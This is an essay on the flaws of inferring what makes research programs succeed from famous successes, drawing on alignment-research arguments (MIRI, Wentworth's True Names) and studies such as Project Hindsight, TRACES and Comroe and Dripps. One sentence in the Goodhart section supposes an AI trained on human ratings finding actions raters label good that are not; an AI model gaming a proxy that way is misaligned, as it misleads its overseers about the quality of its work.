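# Inferring the traits of successful research programs from a few historical cases

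## The argument from past successes and how alignment researchers use it

People who fund, join or manage research often have to choose between research programs years before any of them has produced results. A research program here means a line of work with shared aims, assumptions and methods that several people pursue over years. A common way to choose is to pick a few past programs that turned out well, ask what they had in common, and favour the present programs that look most like them. For example, a funder who admires Bell Labs may look for small groups of theorists who work near engineers.

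The inference has four steps:

1. List some research programs that succeeded.
2. Find traits that they share, where a trait is a feature that an observer could have seen before anyone knew the outcome.
3. Claim that these traits make success more likely.
4. Score present programs by the traits they have.

The main problem with the method is concluding that traits shared by successful programs favour success, because a list of successes doesn't show how often failed programs had the same traits. The method is still appealing because, for research whose results may be decades away, history is almost the only evidence available, and people who refuse to use it tend to choose by taste.

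### Alignment, agent foundations and the usual exemplars

The argument has an unusually large role in research on AI alignment. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) describes alignment as the technical problem of designing, training, inspecting and testing highly capable AI systems so that they produce all and only the outcomes their creators want. Research programs with this aim are called alignment agendas, and many consist of experiments on existing models. Researchers in agent foundations instead look for mathematical accounts of agency, goals, abstraction and related concepts. They ask, for instance, how an agent can reason about a world that contains the agent, or what a reasoner should believe about a mathematical statement it has not yet proved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California,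 started much of this work under the name "highly reliable agent designs".

What these researchers hope to end up with is a formalism, a mathematical framework meant to make an informal concept exact. The usual exemplars are these:

- Kolmogorov's probability (1933) treats chance as a measure: events get non-negative numbers, the whole space gets 1, and the numbers for events that exclude each other add up.
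- Turing's computability (1936) equates what a person could calculate by rote with what a simple machine can do by reading and writing symbols on a tape.
- Shannon's information (1948) measures information by the uncertainty that a message removes, and sets a limit on how fast a noisy channel can carry it.
- Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility (1940s) shows that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few axioms acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function.
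- Pearl's causal models (1980s onward) use graphs to separate what follows from seeing that something is so from what follows from making it so.

All five are survivors that people still use and remember as successes, but they do not necessarily fit everything people apply them to. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher who works on abstraction, gives an example in the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. Coherence theorems, which are related to the von Neumann–Morgenstern result, seem to imply that a trader from whom nobody can extract free money must be maximizing some expected utility. Nobody can easily extract free money from a financial market, so a market should have a utility function, but economists have shown that in general it does not. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 shares of Apple and 100 of Google, and later hold 150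 of each. They may then be willing to swap the shares one for one, or two for one, depending on which traders grew rich in between. The theorems tacitly assume that preferences do not depend on this kind of history, and Wentworth takes the mismatch as a strong hint that the current mathematics of ideal agents needs repair. Even a famous success is therefore hard to use as a model, because a new program could resemble it in what worked or in what it left out.

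### Two versions from MIRI

MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013), a short blog post, is a nearly pure example of the argument. It begins with causality. For centuries philosophers wondered how anyone could learn what causes what. Some thought it was impossible, or possible only by experiment, while others refined concepts such as counterfactuals, probability and correlation. In the 1990s, Pearl and others used probabilistic graphical models to show that one can sometimes infer causal relations from data without an experiment. Engineers then wrote software that uses this mathematics to do so in seconds. MIRI describes this history as a progression from philosophy to mathematics to engineering, and places the problems of "Friendly AI", its name at the time for powerful and reliably benevolent AI, in the same progression.

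MIRI then places particular problems along the path from philosophy through mathematics to engineering. Causal analysis has completed it. Douglas Hofstadter's idea of "superrationality", on which players who reason alike should cooperate because they can expect to reach the same decision, seems to have mostly become mathematics, with a little engineering done. For the problem of how an AI could rewrite itself and keep its purpose, researchers have put only toy versions of two parts into mathematical form. MIRI adds that they built these to gain insight and don't claim to have solved the philosophical problem. The question of what people want from a Friendly AI is still at the philosophical stage.

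This inference rests on one finished case, and the account of that case is tidier than the documented history of causal modelling, in which geneticists and economists were using path diagrams and structural equations decades before the 1990s. The stages of the path are also visible only in hindsight. A question that will become mathematics in ten years and one that never will can both look like philosophy today. Placing a problem on the spectrum shows where it is now, but not whether it is moving.

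The best part of MIRI's post is its warning that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out". Its example is Solomonoff induction, a formal method of prediction from the 1960s that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. The method halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length, so short explanations dominate. Some very sophisticated thinkers announced that this solved the problem of inductive inference. MIRI says it does not fully solve the problem, for relatively subtle reasons, and that a mistake of that kind could be fatal in the design of a self-improving AI. Engineers had also implemented approximations to Solomonoff induction only for very limited applications.

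Rice and Manheim report an objection to MIRI's whole agenda from Daniel Dewey, then a program officer at the funder Open Philanthropy. He named Solomonoff induction and AIXI, a model of an ideal agent built on it, as work very close to MIRI's that did not seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. Solomonoff induction is exact, general and elegant, like the successes that researchers cite. Someone who lists successes will probably either leave it out or count it as one of them, and in either case these traits will seem to lead to success.

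Five years later MIRI made a broader version of the argument. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) explains that the purpose of the work is "deconfusion", which means making it possible for people to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. His first example is infinity, which the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about in ways that a university student today need not be. He then says that the history of science is full of researchers who held mostly correct intuitions for a long time before anyone formalized them. Michael Faraday recorded his understanding of electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams, and James Clerk Maxwell, who had read Faraday, put it into a few equations. Archimedes did useful work in calculus about two thousand years before people could simply teach it to one another. Soares argues that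 the eventual formalization is what let each field build properly and quickly.

A footnote adds Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, Cauchy's overhaul of real analysis, complex numbers and the formal foundations of mathematics. Soares introduces these as examples of deconfusion that gave rise to a rich and healthy field, so he chose them by their outcome. Examples chosen this way can illustrate what deconfusion looks like, but they can't be used to estimate how often it works. The Faraday case could also support a different conclusion, that formal work should wait until there are many experimental results, because the intuitions that Maxwell formalized came from a very long run of experiments.

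Rice and Manheim separate four arguments for formal work on agents that people had conflated. The weakest is that this work has some incidental use. The deconfusion argument is that people must become less confused about agency before anyone can align advanced systems. Two stronger arguments are that the work will produce a theory precise enough to build an agent from the ground up, or one precise enough to predict the behaviour of an arbitrary agent. Rice and Manheim tie the appeal to history to the deconfusion argument, which does not require a precise theory because being much less confused may be enough. Yet nearly all the exemplars are finished and precise theories. If partial clarity is the goal, the relevant cases would be episodes in which people became somewhat clearer about a concept, never formalized it, and still built something safely.

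### Wentworth's True Names

Wentworth (2022) begins *Why Agent Foundations?* with Goodhart's law and brings in history later. The law is that when people optimize hard for a proxy, it stops being a good proxy. Wentworth tells the story of a Soviet factory that produced huge numbers of tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded the count, and heavy lumps of steel when they rewarded the weight. An AI trained to do what human raters label "good" would be in the factory's position, but far more capable of finding actions that raters would label "good" but that aren't.

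Wentworth uses an example from security to argue that such a gap is avoidable. Engineers designing a device that handles secrets worry that it leaks information through stray radio waves, so they make sure that the radio signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. An adversary still recovers the secrets by using fourth-order statistics. If the engineers had achieved zero mutual information instead, no adversary could have learned anything about the internal signals from the radio waves.

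The mathematics is worth a moment. Correlation measures only how well a straight line relates two quantities. Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y = X². The covariance is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y] = E[X³] − 0 = 0, so the correlation is zero, and yet anyone who sees Y knows whether X is 0. Mutual information is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

with the sum over all pairs of values that can occur. It equals zero exactly when X and Y are independent, and then no processing of Y, however ingenious, improves a guess about X. In the little example it comes to about 0.92 bits.

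Wentworth calls a mathematical formulation a True Name if it is robust enough to keep working as intended under heavy optimization. He concludes that finding one "is absolutely possible and does happen", but adds that the skill is so rare that most people will never have encountered it firsthand. On his account, agent foundations is the search for the True Names of optimization, goals, world models, abstraction and so on.

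Readers criticized the example in the comments. One pointed out that nobody can confirm from a finite sample that mutual information is exactly zero, and that in a physical device it never will be. Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law is not about small errors. If a proxy is within ε of the true value everywhere, the option with the highest proxy value is at most 2ε worse than the best option, because the proxy can overrate the first by ε and underrate the second by ε. The damage comes from proxies that are close in familiar conditions and far off elsewhere. This seems right, though someone must still show that the proxy is close everywhere. Another reader noted that a radio signal and a record of electricity use can each be independent of a secret key and still reveal it together. The theorem also holds up against this objection, but engineers can rely on it only if they have listed everything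 the adversary can observe.

Wentworth also mentions cases where people did well without a formalism. Competition and reputation produced decent nails long before economists had robust mathematics for markets, and one-time pad encryption looked obviously secure before anyone could prove it. He answers that people also got markets and encryption wrong, repeatedly and sometimes disastrously, and that with advanced AI the error might look fine until it was too late. This argument is about the harm mistakes can do and does not depend on how often the search for True Names succeeds.

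### Possible, common, or helped by a trait

"History shows that formal work succeeds" can mean three different things. The possibility claim is that at least one informal concept has a formulation that holds up. The frequency claim is that a good share of serious attempts produce one. The trait claim is that attempts with a certain feature do better than attempts without it, and that the feature is the reason.

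A single sound case proves the possibility claim but gives almost no support to the others. Supporting the frequency claim requires counting all attempts, including the failures. Supporting the trait claim requires comparing programs that had the trait with programs that lacked it, plus some reason to think that the trait helped cause the success rather than merely accompanying it.

One commenter under Wentworth's post asked whether it would be better to look at a range of examples instead of one, and to call his point reasonable if and only if some cases of effectively perfect proxies turned up. Wentworth's main argument needs only one example, because he was answering people who believe that everything is an imperfect proxy and that nobody can ever avoid Goodhart's law, and a single counterexample refutes a universal claim. A range would still be useful in case his chosen example was faulty,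 as other readers alleged.

The commenter's proposal is too weak to support the frequency claim, because "some cases" of success will turn up in any large enough history, whatever the success rate. Wentworth later gave a long list in the comments, including temperature, force, pressure, mass and charge from physics, and continuity, probability and causality from mathematics. The list makes the possibility claim about as secure as such a claim can be, but it has no bearing on the frequency claim because it includes only successes. Wentworth's remark about a rare skill suggests that he would not put the frequency very high. In the same discussion, he said that it would count as contrary evidence if many smart people with strong incentives failed to find a clean formulation.

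The same commenter also conceded that the True Name for information leakage does not show that human values, goals or corrigibility (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it) have True Names too. The example removes a general reason for despair, but researchers still have to make the case for any particular concept.

Other passages do claim that successful theories have particular traits. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth compares his work to Isaac Newton's in the 1660s. Newton had to work out force, mass and acceleration together, and the simple relation between them, F = ma, showed that he had the right concepts. Wentworth expects intelligence, agency, optimization and world models to be worked out together in the same way. Rice and Manheim quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, predicting that techniques fit for a safe AI will probably have very simple cores. Yudkowsky's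 example is causal models, whose core concept is simple even though what Pearl proved about them is complex. A tight relation among concepts and a simple core are both plausible marks of a good theory. But each claim is supported here by only one famous success, and phlogiston theory, which failed, also had a simple core.

### What a list of successes leaves out

Two quantities make the gap exact. The base rate is the share of all programs in a class that succeed. The likelihood ratio of a trait is how common the trait is among successes divided by how common it is among failures. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, combines them:

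posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The prior odds come from the base rate, and the posterior odds are the odds for a program known to have the trait.

In an invented example, 10 of 100 attempts to formalize a concept succeed, and 9 of those 10 have a simple core. If 60 of the 90 failures also have one, then 9 of the 69 attempts with a simple core succeed, so such an attempt has a 13 percent chance of success instead of the overall 10 percent (a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.667 = 1.35). If only 9 of the 90 failures have one, then 9 of the 18 attempts with a simple core succeed, and the chance is 50 percent (a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9). A historian who studied only the 10 successes would find 9 simple cores in either case, and could not tell whether the trait was nearly worthless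 or very informative.

In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) defends doing this research almost entirely through mathematics and philosophy, and uses the theory of computation as his model. He writes that Alan Turing was trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers, and he doubts that experiments resolved any issue in Turing's 1936 paper. A commenter who had read Andrew Hodges' biography of Turing objected that Turing developed the theory to solve a problem in pure mathematics, David Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical procedure could decide every statement of formal logic. If the commenter is right, Turing's success doesn't suggest that researchers should aim at a practical end, but something close to the opposite.

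Another critic in that discussion complained of a huge selection effect, because people hear about the elegant mathematics that later proved useful and never about the rest. The critic added that computation may be almost unique in how neatly it can be formalized. A reader replied with a list of concepts that grew from first-principles thinking, including Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, Landauer's limit on the energy cost of erasing information, information theory and Turing machines. The same reader made the stronger points that most experiments also lead to nothing useful, so a low base rate for theory means little unless it is compared with the rate for empirical work, and that base rates leave out how much the successes are worth. If one formalism in a hundred is valuable enough to justify the work on all of them, a 1 percent chance of success may be worth taking.

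Both points are correct, and they can justify funding some formal work. They are less helpful to a funder who has five formal proposals and money for one, and who needs to know which traits distinguish the proposals that will work. Neither side in the exchange knew how many formal programs had failed, or how many of those had also started from first principles.

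## Deciding what counts as a program, a success and a contribution

Anyone counting the failed formal programs, or even the successful ones, first has to decide what a program is, what it must do to succeed, and which earlier work gets credit for the result. These decisions can determine the answer before anyone examines any cases. In the 1960s, two US government agencies made these decisions differently and reached opposite conclusions about basic research, which is research that people do to understand something, without a particular use in mind.

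### Project Hindsight and TRACES

The Department of Defense wanted to know which parts of its research spending had paid off. For Project Hindsight, teams of military and civilian specialists examined 20 weapon systems and other equipment, including the Polaris missile, the C-141 transport aircraft and a night-vision scope. They looked for science and technology in each that its predecessor had lacked. Then they asked the current user of each novelty where it came from, and asked that source the same question, until they found the people who had first had the idea. The unit of the study was the event, defined as someone having a new idea and doing the first work to show that it is feasible. The final report, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), covers 710 events. The teams classed 91 percent of them as technology and 9 percent as science,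 and 98 percent of the science came from people who had a practical problem in mind.

In 1968 the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, published its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (TRACES). Its researchers chose five civilian innovations: magnetic ferrites (ceramic magnets used in electronics), the video tape recorder, the oral contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a way of studying short-lived molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas. They traced the histories back as far as the 1850s and classed about 70 percent of the key events as non-mission research, done for the sake of knowledge.

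Hindsight suggests funding research aimed at definite needs, while TRACES suggests funding scientists to follow their curiosity. Much of this disagreement comes from how the two agencies set up their studies.

### How the set-up produced the answer

The most important difference is how far back they looked. Hindsight's teams traced a technology back only to the date of its predecessor system, generally after 1945, though they accepted some science from as early as 1935. Suppose a device's history contains 20 pieces of curiosity-driven science from before 1945, one more from after 1945, and nine pieces of engineering from after 1945. A team that starts in 1945 will correctly count ten events and find that 10 percent are basic research. A team that starts in 1850 will correctly count 30 and find that 70 percent are.

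The real figures suggest that something like this happened. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering traced fewer than 16 percent of the technology events to science done after 1935. The rest came from nineteenth-century theory, trial and error, or inventions that needed no scientific explanation, so some of them rested on basic science too old for the teams to count. The office also estimated that basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. Engineers developed most of these systems in the 1950s and early 1960s, so postwar undirected research had hardly had time to reach them.

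Lyons, Chait and Long (2006) make a reasonable defence of a short window in *Critical Technology Events in the Development of Selected Army Weapons Systems*, their follow-up to Hindsight. The US Army's science and technology executive had asked for histories of successful weapons, hoping to find the common factors behind them. Lyons and his co-authors studied the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter, and the Stinger and Javelin missiles, and counted only improvements on each weapon's predecessor. They write that they could have traced the tank's infrared sights back to the quantum theory of the early twentieth century, but that this would have explained little about what was critical in developing that tank. Most of the 134 events they counted fell late in development. They warn against concluding from this that basic research matters little, because the late work draws on knowledge that somebody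 had to produce first.

This is a good defence for a manager who has to run the next tank program, since nobody can go back and fund quantum theory. It is much weaker for someone choosing between research programs that may take decades, because they may be deciding whether to fund today's equivalent of quantum theory.

Hindsight's teams also gave every event the same weight. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering defends this with the example of the transistor, which would have been little use in a missile's guidance computer if the capacitors had still been large and leaky and the power had come from lead batteries. If a system needs all its parts, no part matters more to that system than another. But the argument fails across systems, and for advances that engineers could have replaced with something else. Equal weighting counts an improvement in welding aluminium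 for a howitzer as much as a basic advance in transistors. The office picked out four groups of scientific events because so many systems relied on them: information and filter theory, inertial guidance, rocket engines and propellants, and transistors with the small components that go with them. The first group includes Shannon's theory, one of the usual exemplars in agent foundations. If the teams had weighted events by how many systems used them, science's share would probably have been higher.

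The number of events also depends on where one stops and the next begins. The teams wanted events short enough for a single manager to have been in charge, but a decade of theoretical work could reasonably be one event or thirty. These choices can affect budgets. The office used the counts and the typical cost of an event to draw the "possible conclusion" that spending on mathematics and the physical sciences should be about a tenth of spending on weapons technology. It limited this conclusion to research whose only aim is knowledge for weapons, but the calculation still gives a weld and a transistor equal value.

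Hindsight's teams also sorted research by kind, calling it directed if it began with a stated problem and undirected if it began with a phenomenon that someone wanted to understand. The office admitted that these definitions were arbitrary and described only the two ends of a spectrum. Much of the important work lies in between. According to the office, most of the research in the four widely used groups was independent of any particular weapon, but the people who guided it knew in detail what was troubling design engineers. Shannon worked for a telephone company and published a general theory of communication, and careful historians could disagree about whether to class that work as directed or non-mission research.

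The choice of innovations also affected the findings. Most of Hindsight's systems were improved versions of something that already existed, and improvements tend to come from engineering. The office conceded that the first atomic bomb would be an exception, because it apparently resulted from a very few events involving Einstein, Fermi and some other physicists. The selection in TRACES favored basic research. Two of its five innovations, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are tools for scientific research, so they unsurprisingly came largely out of basic research.

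Each agency got a result that suited it, and the choice of time window, weights and innovations was enough to produce that result without anyone falsifying anything. The Defense Department had paid for roughly 60 percent of the relevant research in the country but, by Hindsight's count, had supported about 95 percent of the knowledge that went into its weapons. In the preface to the final report, the department gives this as a reason to keep asking for research money. The journalist Daniel Greenberg reported in *Science* that the National Science Foundation had raised concerns about a draft in 1966. The department then replaced one of its conclusions with a milder one, and both fit the same 710 events. The original conclusion was that recent undirected research had contributed very little, and the new one was that recent research in science had contributed most when it was oriented.

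### What Hindsight left out, and the case of NAVAHO

The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering warned readers against the conclusion many of them drew. The preface states that the study did not examine the role of basic science. The summary adds that nobody can validly infer the value of the whole body of knowledge from the findings, and that people who knew no wave mechanics could hardly have invented the transistor.

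A more serious limitation is that the teams studied only research whose results they knew someone had used. The chapter on the validity of the method gives about a page to the "Investigation of Failures", but the sample itself excluded failed research. So none of Hindsight's percentages is a success rate. For example, science produced 9 percent of the useful events. If it had received 5 percent of the effort, it would have been nearly twice as productive as technology, but if it had received 20 percent, it would have been less than half as productive.

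Whether the NAVAHO missile program succeeded depends on how success is defined. The Air Force wanted the missile when guidance and propulsion were completely inadequate for it, so it gave researchers specific but generous objectives and let them pursue several approaches at once. It cancelled the missile in 1957. Yet the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering lists NAVAHO among the programs that Hindsight's teams repeatedly credited with knowledge used in other weapons, and treats it as the strongest support for planning research around a definite goal.

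The NAVAHO missile program counts as a failure if success means delivering a missile, but as a success if it means contributing technology to later missiles. Its traits, such as aiming far beyond existing technology and trying several methods in parallel, will look harmful under the first definition and helpful under the second. The second definition can also mislead, because a cancelled program meets it only by leaving something useful behind, and others run the same way may have left nothing.

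How a study defines a contributor can make contributors appear to share a trait. Hindsight's teams could describe an event only after finding the people behind it, and they covered a larger share of the events where those people were easy to reach. The office then noticed that its contributors had changed employers less often than a comparison group of defence engineers, despite having worked longer, and concluded that staying with one employer leads to successful work. That may be true, but people who stay are also easier to find years later, so the search may have favoured them.

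### The same dispute in medicine

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps objected to policymakers applying Hindsight's lessons to medicine, and did their own study, *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976). They asked physicians to name the most important advances in heart and lung medicine and had specialists vote on the answers. The final ten included cardiac surgery, drugs for high blood pressure and the prevention of polio. Comroe and Dripps listed 137 bodies of knowledge these advances had needed, and selected 529 key articles with the help of consultants. They found that 41 percent of the articles had no clinical aim when written, and that 62 percent reported basic research.

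The gap between the two figures comes from two definitions. An article had a clinical aim if its authors mentioned an interest in diagnosing, treating, preventing or explaining a disease, even briefly, anywhere except in speculation at the end. An article was basic if the investigator tried to work out the mechanism behind an effect, with or without a clinical aim. Grant, Green and Mason (2003) reprint the tables in *From Bedside to Bench*. In them, 37 percent of the entries are basic research without a clinical aim and 25 percent are basic research with one. Hindsight's teams would probably have called basic research with a clinical aim directed, which would have cut the headline figure from 62 percent to 37. The results also depend on which advances are chosen. Only 16 percent of the key articles on polio had no clinical aim, compared with 56 percent of those on new diagnostic methods.

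Grant and colleagues tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies. They surveyed doctors, nurses and other staff to pick the leading advances, but then struggled to decide what counts as an essential body of knowledge. Applied strictly, the idea gave every advance the same generic path from a basic discovery through animal experiments to human trials, while applied loosely, it gave them no natural place to stop. For example, one advance was antenatal steroids, which doctors give to women at risk of an early delivery so that the baby's lungs mature faster. The evidence had existed for some time, but the treatment spread widely only after researchers combined the earlier trials in a meta-analysis. The statistical method for combining trials was therefore essential too, and it had its own history. Grant and colleagues also found no repeatable way to decide which papers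 were "key". They concluded that the original study, as reported, was not repeatable, reliable or valid.

So they tried a more mechanical method. They took papers published between 1995 and 1999 on five of the advances, collected everything those papers cited, and kept the most-cited 5 percent. They did this twice more, which gave four generations of papers, and classed each paper as basic or clinical by the journal it appeared in. They report in their summary that between 2 and 21 percent of the research was basic after four generations, but their table gives 23 percent for antenatal steroids.

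This is only weak evidence against Comroe and Dripps. More than a third of the papers appeared in journals that nobody had classified. Without them, the basic share of the oldest generation runs from about 3 percent for ultrasound to 39 percent for replacement surfactant, a substance that keeps the lungs of premature babies from collapsing. The time window matters here too, since the four generations span only 13 to 21 years. Counting all papers, the basic share rises from 11 percent in the newest generation to 23 percent in the oldest for antenatal steroids, and from 8 to 21 percent for surfactant. Going back another 20 years might have raised both figures further. Ultrasound and intravenous feeding show no such rise.

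Grant and colleagues caution against reading too much into their numbers. Their failure to repeat the original study is more informative than the new percentages, because it shows that two competent teams asking how much basic research lies behind an advance can't expect the same answer unless they first agree on nearly every definition.

### What it means for a formalism to hold up

Histories of mathematical theories have the same difficulty. "This formalism held up" can mean that mathematicians still accept its theorems, that universities still teach it, that engineers use it, or that it solved the problem its inventors built it for.

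Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility does well on the first three. Nobody disputes the theorem, economics students learn it, and analysts use it to compare risky decisions. The fourth is harder, because von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted a foundation for a theory of economic behaviour, and people often don't behave as the theory requires. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices that show this. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many people take the certain million. The second is between an 11 percent chance of $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $5 million, and many of the same people choose the chance of $5 million.

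Write u(1) and u(5) for the utility of $1 million and $5 million, and set the utility of nothing to zero. The first choice implies

u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1), and therefore 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5).

The second implies 0.10 u(5) > 0.11 u(1). No utility function satisfies both. Defenders reply that the theorem concerns how people ought to choose, so the people are mistaken. That may be right, but an economist predicting behaviour would judge the theory by a different standard.

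The lambda calculus of the American logician Alonzo Church failed at its original purpose and then succeeded at another. In 1932 Church published a system of logic that he hoped would serve as a foundation for mathematics. Three years later his students Stephen Kleene and J. B. Rosser proved that it was inconsistent, which made it worthless as a foundation. Church kept the part that dealt with functions. In 1936 he used it to settle Hilbert's decision problem, as Turing also did that year, and designers of programming languages have borrowed from it since the late 1950s. Church has one success in one attempt if the 1932 and 1936 systems count as a single program, but one in two if they count as separate programs. The way a historian groups work into programs can therefore change the base rate of success as much as the facts do.

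Wentworth's standard is stricter than any of these, because a True Name has to hold up under strong optimization. Correlation is sound, widely taught and widely used, but it fails that standard in his example of the leaking device. The usual exemplars in the alignment argument are famous for lasting in textbooks and engineering. A trait that helps a theory last there, such as being general enough to teach in many fields, may not make it any safer to give to a powerful optimizer.

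### Programs that have no outcome yet

Some programs are neither successes nor failures because they are too young or because nobody is working on them now. Statisticians call such cases censored. In a medical trial, a patient who is still alive when the trial ends has a censored survival time, because the researchers know only that the patient lived past the end of the trial.

Whether a research program counts as a success can depend on when it is judged, as the history of neural networks shows. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a simple network that could learn to sort patterns. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such networks could not compute some basic things, and interest fell. A historian writing in 1975 would probably have listed the program as a failure. By 1995 researchers knew how to train networks with several layers, and engineers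 were using them to read handwritten cheques, but many people in machine learning preferred methods with better theoretical guarantees. The program would then have counted as a modest success. By 2015 neural networks had become the dominant approach to speech and image recognition, and the program would have counted as a triumph.

In all three histories, an observer in 1960 could have seen that the program took loose inspiration from biology, relied on learning instead of explicit rules, and had little theory to explain when it would work. Each of these traits would have looked like a mark of failure in 1975 and a mark of success by 2015.

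There are standard ways to handle censoring. Suppose that someone is following ten programs. Two succeed in their first ten years. Three more are only ten years old, so nobody can follow them any further yet. Of the five that remain, one succeeds in its second decade. If every unresolved program counts as a failure, the success rate is 3 in 10, or 30 percent. The better method works out the chance of going without success in each decade among the programs that were actually under observation, and multiplies:

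1 − (8/10 × 4/5) = 0.36.

So the estimated chance of success within 20 years is 36 percent. This assumes that the young programs have the same prospects as the older ones had at their age, which may be false if researchers have already solved the easy problems. Dormant programs are even harder to assess, because they look the same as dead ones until somebody revives them.

Defenders of any program that has produced nothing can also use censoring as an excuse, saying that the program needs more time and citing neural networks as a case where critics gave up too soon. The only real protection is to set a deadline before looking at the cases, and to base it on what the decision requires. With a deadline of 30 years from the perceptron, neural networks had at best a weak claim to success, and a funder in 1958 who needed results by 1988 would have been right to judge them that way. Similarly,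 in alignment, a formal theory of goals that researchers finish in 2070 would be a failure for people who needed it in the 2030s, even if it were then taught for centuries.

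## Finding the failures as well as the successes

Someone who has fixed a definition of success and a deadline can begin to gather cases. Successes are easy to find because they have textbooks, anniversaries and biographies. Most failed programs left a few papers that nobody cites, and some left nothing. A person who collects the cases that are easiest to find will therefore end up mostly with successes, and concluding from these alone what makes a program succeed is survivorship bias. Political scientists call the underlying mistake selection on the outcome, or on the "dependent variable", which means choosing cases because of how they turned out and then using the same cases to explain why they turned out that way.

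### Two hundred programs

Suppose that a field has had 200 research programs and that 10 of them succeeded, which is a base rate of 5 percent. In 8 of the 10, the founder had trained as a physicist. Whether a funder should prefer physicists depends on how many of the 190 failures also had physicists as founders:

| Failures with a physicist | All programs with a physicist | Chance of success with a physicist | Chance of success without one |
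|---|---|---|---|
| 76 of 190 | 84 | 8 in 84, or 9.5% | 2 in 116, or 1.7% |
| 152 of 190 | 160 | 8 in 160, or 5% | 2 in 40, or 5% |
| 171 of 190 | 179 | 8 in 179, or 4.5% | 2 in 21, or 9.5% |

If 76 of the failures had physicists, programs with physicists succeeded at nearly twice the base rate. If 152 did, having physicists doesn't predict success, and if 171 did, the funder should avoid physicists. A historian who studies only the successes can't tell which of these is true.

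The historian can use a random sample instead of tracking down all 190 failures. A sample of 20 would include about 8 programs with physicists if the trait helps and about 16 if it makes no difference. But the sample has to be random. If 152 of the failures had physicists and 38 did not, the trait is worthless. The historian might find all 38 failures without physicists but only 38 of the 152 with them, perhaps because physicists tend to drop a failed idea without writing it up. The historian would then count 8 successes among 46 programs with physicists (17 percent) and 2 among 40 without (5 percent). The trait would seem to more than triple the chance of success, and the historian would be more confident in it than before, having made an effort to include failures.

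Jerker Denrell, who studied organizations at Stanford, argued in 2003 that something like this happens whenever people learn management from successful companies. Companies with unsuccessful strategies either go out of business or change what they do, so evidence about those strategies becomes scarce (Stanford GSB, 2004). The same thing happens inside companies, which promote the managers who do well and get rid of the ones who do badly. Denrell's main point was that a risky practice, one that makes results more extreme without making them better on average, will look good to people who see only the survivors.

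For example, imagine 100 cautious companies that each make $5 million a year, and 100 that bet everything on one product. Fifty of the bets make $30 million each, and the other fifty lose $20 million each and bankrupt their companies. The companies that bet also average $5 million. But anyone who surveys the companies still in business will find 50 that bet and made $30 million and 100 cautious ones that made $5 million, and will probably recommend betting everything on one product.

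Ambitious theoretical work is much like the bet. A program that catalogues data usually leaves behind at least the data, but an attempt to find the one right formalism for a subject may leave nothing usable. So if we look only at the programs that survived, ambition will look wiser than it was. That does not make ambition a mistake, since those who took the bet did as well on average as everyone else, but they were taking a risk.

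### Adding the slow-growing countries

Political scientists have some examples of conclusions that changed when someone added the missing cases. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, reviewed research on why a few developing countries grew so quickly after 1960. Scholars usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. In all five, the government tightly controlled workers during the years of fastest growth, and many scholars concluded that weak unions helped the economy.

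Geddes scored developing countries on how much they repressed labour. A country got a 1 if unions were free and strikes were fairly common, and a 4 if unions were illegal or fully controlled by the state, strikes never happened, or workers faced severe violence. She left out communist countries, very small ones, rich oil exporters and those with long civil wars, and compared the scores of the rest with their growth per person from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for 7 percent of the variation in growth, and the slope was slightly negative. Among the countries at least as advanced as South Korea, it accounted for 1 percent. Governments in slow-growing countries had repressed workers just as often, so the five famous cases had never been evidence for the theory. Geddes notes that comparing two variables cannot refute the theory, since a link might appear after controlling for other things.

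She also found a less obvious version of the problem. Among seven East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth, and this time the more repressive countries tended to grow faster. Specialists on East Asia had not picked these countries for their success, but the region grew by an average of 5.2 percent a year, compared with 2.2 percent in Latin America and 1 percent in Africa, so studying only that region had much the same effect as choosing countries for their high growth. A historian who studied every project at Bell Labs, including the ones that failed, would have a similar problem, because Bell Labs is famous for doing unusually well.

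The end date of a history can also depend on the outcome. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that inflation in Chile would come under control as groups competing for income learned that competing was futile. His data ended in 1961, after inflation had dropped from 33 percent in 1959 to 5 and then 10 percent. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign that the groups had learned this. Histories of research programs also often end when the program succeeds.

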